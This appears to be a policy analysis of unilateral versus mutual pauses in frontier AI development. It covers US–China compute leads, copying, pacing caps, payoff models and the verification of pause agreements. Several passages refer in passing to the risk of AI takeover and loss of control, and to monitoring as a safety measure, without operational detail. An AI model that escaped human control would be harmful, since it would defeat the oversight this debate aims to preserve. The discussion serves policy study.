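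Larger chip sales to China could have a similar effect. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling and 10 times as much with continued smuggling. Approving sales of a more advanced Nvidia chip would have cut the advantage to about 2 to 1. Anthropic cites a study that estimates an advantage of 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its rules.

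The calculation also assumes that American companies restart at full speed as soon as the pause ends. If researchers have left and the companies need three months to rebuild their teams, a six-month pause sets them back about as much as a nine-month pause with an immediate restart. Parrack's figure of 1.9 also applies only when both sides have equally capable models. If China had pulled ahead and its better models were doing more of its research, the American speed advantage would shrink while the United States was trying to catch up.

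### When AI does the research

The assumption about automated research is the one most likely to overturn these results. According to a summary by the Institute for Progress (IFP), the employees of frontier companies who signed the July 2026 open letter believe their companies are close to fully automating AI research.

Automating AI research could strengthen the American position, because automated researchers run on chips. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which near-superintelligent systems, each as productive as the best human researchers, multiply the supply of research talent a thousandfold. Progress becomes only 25 times faster, because experiments still need compute. On that model, China's larger supply of human scientists would do little to make up for its shortage of chips.

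The same speed-up makes a lead of months much easier to lose. A country whose research ran 25 times faster would cover seven months of today's progress in about nine days. Even at three times today's speed, it would take only 10 weeks. If China automated its research during an American pause, it could overtake the United States within weeks, and America's advantage in chips would help little until its companies had restarted. A pause is much safer if it begins well before China can automate its research than if it begins just before.

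It is unclear how close that point is. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 article on automated research, treats the size of the speed-up as an open question and gives a doubling time of seven months for AI's abilities in software development. By November, the evaluator METR had measured a faster rate. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the length of the software tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. A seven-month lead equals one doubling at the older rate and almost two at the newer one, so each month of pause now gives up more capability than it used to.

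### Full halts, pacing and safety rules

Everything so far concerns a full halt. Most of the proposals under discussion in 2026 would cost less.

Alexander bases his estimate of what safety legislation costs on the organisations that already test models for dangerous abilities. The two best known spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same testing, which is about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training a future model would cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise this to about 1%, and he adds another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits, for a total of 2%. A company that could have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best could then train one 9.8 times the size. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so by his figures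 the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

His estimate covers laws requiring companies to publish plans, run tests and report dangers, but not costlier measures that companies adopt voluntarily, such as OpenAI's monitoring.

Parrack suggests a middle option, pacing, which would cap the compute that companies use for frontier research while they continue to deploy AI. On Parrack's figures, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research with about 29% of its compute (1/3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The United States would also keep its advantage in deployment. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

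Lifland and colleagues describe several ways to enforce a slowdown. The first, which they regard as a stopgap, is a halt in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. One longer-term option reserves at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish. Another lets companies use a model for AI research only once it is about nine months old.

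Three months later, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a cap on the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (the runaway progress that might follow once AI improves itself) by about a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute this way. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, cutting that share to 15% would reduce research speed to 48% of normal.

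The next table applies the same arithmetic to one year, starting with an American lead of 7 months. The middle column assumes that China keeps its full pace whatever the United States does. The last column assumes that China can no longer copy American work and so moves at 0.53 of normal American speed.

| American policy for a year | Lead if China keeps full pace | Lead if China works unaided |
|---|---|---|
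| Safety rules costing 2% | 6.9 months | 12.6 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | 0.8 months | 6.5 months |
| Six-month halt, then full speed | 1 month | 6.7 months |
| Halt for the whole year | 5 months behind | 0.7 months |

Safety rules barely affect the lead in either column. The cap and the six-month halt reduce it by about the same amount. Whether the United States can adopt either and stay ahead depends almost entirely on how much of China's speed comes from American work, so better security can substitute for a larger lead. Parrack argues that pacing would give time to improve security, and that it might not slow progress at all if it prevented setbacks like OpenAI's.

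A year-long halt would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead, even on the favourable assumption. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to prepare longer-lasting measures.

### The case that the lead is too thin to spend

Some people think these estimates are too uncertain to act on. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) argues that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in nuclear missiles during the Cold War, when the United States could always catch up by building faster. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who fears a lead that is "never recoverable" because the side with better AI uses it to improve its next models faster than the other side can follow.

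Brose's company sells AI systems to the military, but his argument does not depend on that. The evidence so far is against the strong form of his argument. Chinese companies have trailed for years but remained competitive with far fewer chips, so a follower can keep up under present conditions. But Brose is talking about self-improving AI, and the record contains no example of that. If he is right, the recovery times calculated above are useless, and a pause that loses the lead by a week could do as much harm as one that loses it by a year.

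A thin lead can also be bad for safety. Anthropic warns that if Chinese labs are close behind or level, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments will be reluctant to regulate. A pause that used up the lead could therefore improve safety research in the United States but leave the country less free to apply it. But Sullivan cautioned at Harvard that the push to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety.

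To account for the sceptics' concern, the United States could set a minimum lead that it will not give up. The longest pause is then the current lead minus this minimum, divided by China's monthly progress. With a 7-month lead and a 3-month minimum, the United States could pause for 4 months if China keeps its full pace, or between 7 and 8 months if China works unaided at 0.53 of that pace. If the true lead is only 4 months, the limit falls to 1 month or just under 2. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 12-month lead and the same minimum, the United States could pause for 9 months even if China kept its full pace.

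## Whether substitution, where it happens, defeats the case for a pause

A pause could still be the better choice even if Chinese companies would do all the work that American companies gave up. The race argument succeeds only if a Chinese lead would also be worse than an American one, and if that harm would exceed the safety gained by pausing.

A simple calculation connects these two conditions. Suppose Americans value a future in which the United States builds very powerful AI safely at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a future in which China builds it safely somewhere in between. If racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and the United States would win, racing is worth 0.6. If China took the lead during a pause and ran the same 40% risk, the pause would be worth 0.6 times the value of a safe Chinese win. That is less than 0.6, so substitution would defeat the case for a pause.

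Suppose the pause lowers the risk to 20%, perhaps because American researchers use the time to develop safety methods that Chinese companies adopt. The pause is then better if a safe Chinese win is worth more than 0.75 (0.6 ÷ 0.8). If Chinese companies were more careless and ran a 50% risk, the pause would be worse however well China treated everyone else. Advocates of a unilateral pause therefore have to show that it lowers the total risk even though a rival carries on.

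### Whether the danger depends on who builds the system

Amodei's case against a unilateral pause assumes that a careful developer can avoid a catastrophe. In his September essay, he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He added in the November sequel that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). So even Amodei does not think the threat of an authoritarian lead would justify building a system that could not be made safe.

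People who fear a Chinese lead can reply that it might be permanent, since a government with far stronger AI than anyone else might never lose power, while countries recover from most accidents. But advocates of a pause worry about losing control of a system more capable than people, and the damage from such an accident would not be confined to one country. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat it as a shared harm that falls on both the developer and its rival. This weakens the case for caring who wins, but it also means an American pause would not protect Americans from a careless Chinese developer.

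Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks a developer's care affects the outcome. He argues that companies can reduce the risk through measures such as closer monitoring during training or delays when something looks dangerous, but that only companies with a lead can spare the time and resources. If the leaders paused, he argues, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, the automation company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

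Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, doubts that a lead of this size would be long enough to make AI safe. He thinks learning to align a superintelligent system, or make it reliably do what people want, will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a careful company with a few months to spare would probably fail too, so it would matter much less who was ahead. If alignment turns out to be easy, even careless companies would succeed. Who builds the system matters most between these extremes, where a few months of extra work could prevent a disaster, but nobody knows whether AI falls within that range.

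### What a brief or easily copied lead is worth

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how a follower slows down as it runs out of work to copy. The follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, it stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest. With constant research speeds, the rule is:

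**time to catch up ÷ lead in months = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u**

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the two are equal, u is 1 and a six-month lead lasts 8.3 months. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and the same lead lasts 12 months.

Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time to a copying share of about 80%. He did not measure how much China copies, so the formula shows what different shares would imply but is not evidence that the true share is that high.

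A follower may also gain little by overtaking the leader. In one of Gan's simulations, both countries agree to a 36-month pause and the follower cheats from the first day. It passes the leader's frozen models, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's normal pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, so the follower benefits only from what it can do while its lead lasts.

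A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if the follower used its better models to launch cyberattacks or sabotage the leader's data centres. Otherwise, such a short lead gives no lasting control. The same is true of an American lead. If Chinese companies can copy American models within months, the United States has less to lose by pausing and less to gain by racing.

### The dispute over stopping alone

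In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI was dangerous began to argue publicly about what careful developers should do if their rivals would not stop. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, started the dispute on 31 October. He sorted the available strategies into two groups:

- **Plan A** is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, in which people research alignment or find ways to make the pause permanent.
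- **Plan C** is the fallback if a global pause fails. The leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts. They spend that time on safety research, then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned just before the others catch up.

Alexander prefers Plan A but objects to activists who pursue it in ways that damage Plan C. He calls their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, as he describes it, careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should resign, and a careful country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if China races on. He argues that if this persuaded only the careful people, the careless ones would be ahead when the race ended.

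Under Plan C, companies stop late because the most advanced models are the most useful ones for alignment research. But they would have to judge when they were about to build something dangerous and how far behind the next company was. If they misjudged either, they could stop too late to prevent a disaster, or release an unsafe system because they wrongly thought a rival was about to overtake them.

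The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied two days later in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He accepted what he considered the strongest point, that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He also accepted that extreme forms of SURA could harm that plan. But he expected reasonable forms to help both plans on balance, though he was unsure. He put the burden of proof on the builders, writing that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

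#### Pauses that end if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops its frontier training but resumes if others do not follow. The company moves its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. It also defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and adapts the definition as others join.

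In the comments on *ai pause will likely backfire*, an opponent of pauses asks whether a temporary national pause would be worse than none if no global pause followed. A conditional pause would limit the loss to the time before development restarts, and the country could use the rest of its lead as Plan C recommends.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed. His criticism is right if nobody else was ever likely to join the pause. Otherwise, whoever pauses loses months of progress in exchange for a chance that others will pause too.

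Restarting is harder than it sounds, because a company would have to decide whether its competitors had really paused too. A competitor might slow its training for its own reasons, or announce a pause and carry on with smaller experiments. Irving therefore argues that a promise to pause if others do is no easier to obtain than a plain decision to pause. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies seldom do.

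#### Buterin's objection and Alexander's reply

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a moral objection in late November. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares Plan C with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalist call to win the race. He finds the tone very different but writes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can to get there before the bad side.

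Buterin judges strategies by what would happen if everyone followed them, an idea he credits partly to Alexander's own earlier writing. Plan C does badly on this test because if American and Chinese developers each consider themselves the careful ones, both will race and neither will see a reason to stop first.

Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but wrote that this would not mean the better side should surrender. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

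Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of a rival already building one. Pace asks whether an employee should stay or should quit and condemn both companies.

The analogies differ mainly in what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine's army can protect Ukraine by winning, so deserting it helps the invader, whereas a doomsday device kills everyone whoever owns it. Alexander's comparisons therefore suit people who think a careful company has a good chance of building superintelligence safely, and Pace's suit people who think it has almost none. Buterin is right that a company following Plan C behaves just like a racer until the final pause, and no law or contract would force it to stop then.

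### Two formal models

Game theorists study such choices by giving each side a payoff for every combination of decisions. An outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing its own decision alone.

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk but slows the state down, so a frontrunner can pause and still win if it is far enough ahead. The result depends on the size of that lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. They find four possible situations:

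| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both consider a loss of control so bad that winning is not worth the risk |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both prefer a joint pause to a race but fear being the only one to stop |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
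| Preemption | Both race | Both fear the other's victory more than catastrophe, most often when they are nearly level |

A frontrunner that pauses alone is exposed in the Subversion case. A mutual pause is stable in Safe Harmony, and also in Trust once each state believes the other will comply. A stable pause is more likely if the winner's advantage is smaller or if there is more doubt that superintelligence is possible.

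Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving towards a stable pause because more people now consider uncontrolled AI dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers and opinion polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Public concern can push a government to act, but the model depends on what Chinese and American leaders believe, which such polls do not measure.

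#### A worked payoff table

Gan supplies numbers for a similar game. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at an extra 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that control. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

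| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The leader does better by advancing whether the follower pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). The follower faces the same choice, so without an agreement both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

This numerical version of the race argument depends heavily on the value of control, for which Gan says there is no evidence. With his other figures unchanged, racing is the better reply to an advancing rival only if control is worth more than about 2.7. Between 2 and 2.7, each country would like to be the only one advancing, but would rather stay paused than join a race. Below 2, pausing is best whatever the rival does. So if a lead gives little control because it is brief or easy to copy, a government could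 rationally pause alone even if its rival filled the gap.

#### How restraint affects the total risk

A lone pause looks better in Gan's simulations of AI progress than in his payoff table. When both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%, and the same pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%. The lone pause works nearly as well because the leader can stop for 12 months before the follower catches up.

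These results assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes its project, perhaps because it can then stop its rival's. If the follower's project also runs to completion, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, compared with 7% under the original assumption. The low figure for a lone pause therefore depends on the careful country finishing first and then controlling what its rival does, which supports part of the race argument.

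A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's model, that takes 0.86% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. The figure is so low because he assumes the follower is weak without copying. With Parrack's estimate that an unaided Chinese lab would work at 0.53 times the American pace, the same formula gives about 14%.

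The timing of a slowdown matters too. Gan finds that some rules reduce the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader mainly late in the race, when a follower that catches up will have very capable systems. One of these rules delays the use of new models in AI research, much as Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would. Lifland is enthusiastic about such waiting periods and estimates that this one would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The two views are compatible if China also slows down, but Gan's result is a good reason to be cautious about a waiting period in the United States alone.

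### Whether restraint could change China's behaviour

So far, the rival has carried on despite the other side's restraint. Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland and colleagues had earlier proposed starting with domestic rules and expanding them into an international arrangement.

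If Beijing is racing because it fears American domination, an American pause might give it less reason to race. A pause might also set an example, because a country that stops developing its most valuable technology shows that it believes its own warnings.

Reducing the follower's fear may not be enough to make it pause. In Gan's table, the follower gains 0.4 by advancing if the leader is also advancing, but 0.7 if the leader has paused, because it then has a chance of winning outright. Setting an example works instead by changing how dangerous the follower thinks advancing is. If Chinese leaders came to think that advancing alone carried a risk of more than 34%, rather than 20%, they would prefer to join the pause.

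Under the same payoffs, a leader that stops and stays stopped gets 2.5 if the follower joins and 0.6 if it does not, compared with 1.0 from racing. Stopping is better on average if the chance of the follower joining is above 21%. A leader that restarts quickly loses less, so it can accept a lower chance. Amodei rates China's chances of joining as "very low", so he could accept every number in the table and still oppose stopping.

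Small steps require less sacrifice but are probably less persuasive. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A Chinese official would have little reason to see such a small sacrifice as proof of alarm. The waiting period may still be useful as practice, because companies that have never slowed down may find it hard to do so in an emergency. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes "capability restraint" as an ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

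A rival may also distrust restraint, as Global Times did with Amodei's first essay. If the United States tightens export controls during a slowdown, Beijing has a reason to see the slowdown as an American plan to stay ahead.

### Cheating and verification

Chinese leaders could praise an American pause, promise to join it and continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did after signing the treaty against biological weapons. The United States could do the same. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any global freeze to be verifiable.

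The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, shows what verification might involve. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities.

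Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. In Gan's example, a country that cheats successfully gets a payoff of 3.2, while one that is caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival restarts. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. A chance just above 32% would therefore deter a government that weighs costs and benefits this way, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

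Each country must also detect cheating early enough to respond, which becomes harder as a pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a cheat can train stronger models faster. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. Faster detection requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends the limit to 25.5 months.

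All these limits fall well short of Plan A's five years. The exact dates mean little because they rest on invented payoffs, but it is plausible that a long pause needs stricter inspection at the end than at the beginning, or limits on how many chips each side can add. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as one with far less, so an agreement may be easier to enforce while China is still short of chips.

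Gan's monitoring cost includes only the resources spent on monitoring. He cites research by Coe and Vaynman arguing that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn what military work it does, so both governments may refuse inspections however little they cost.
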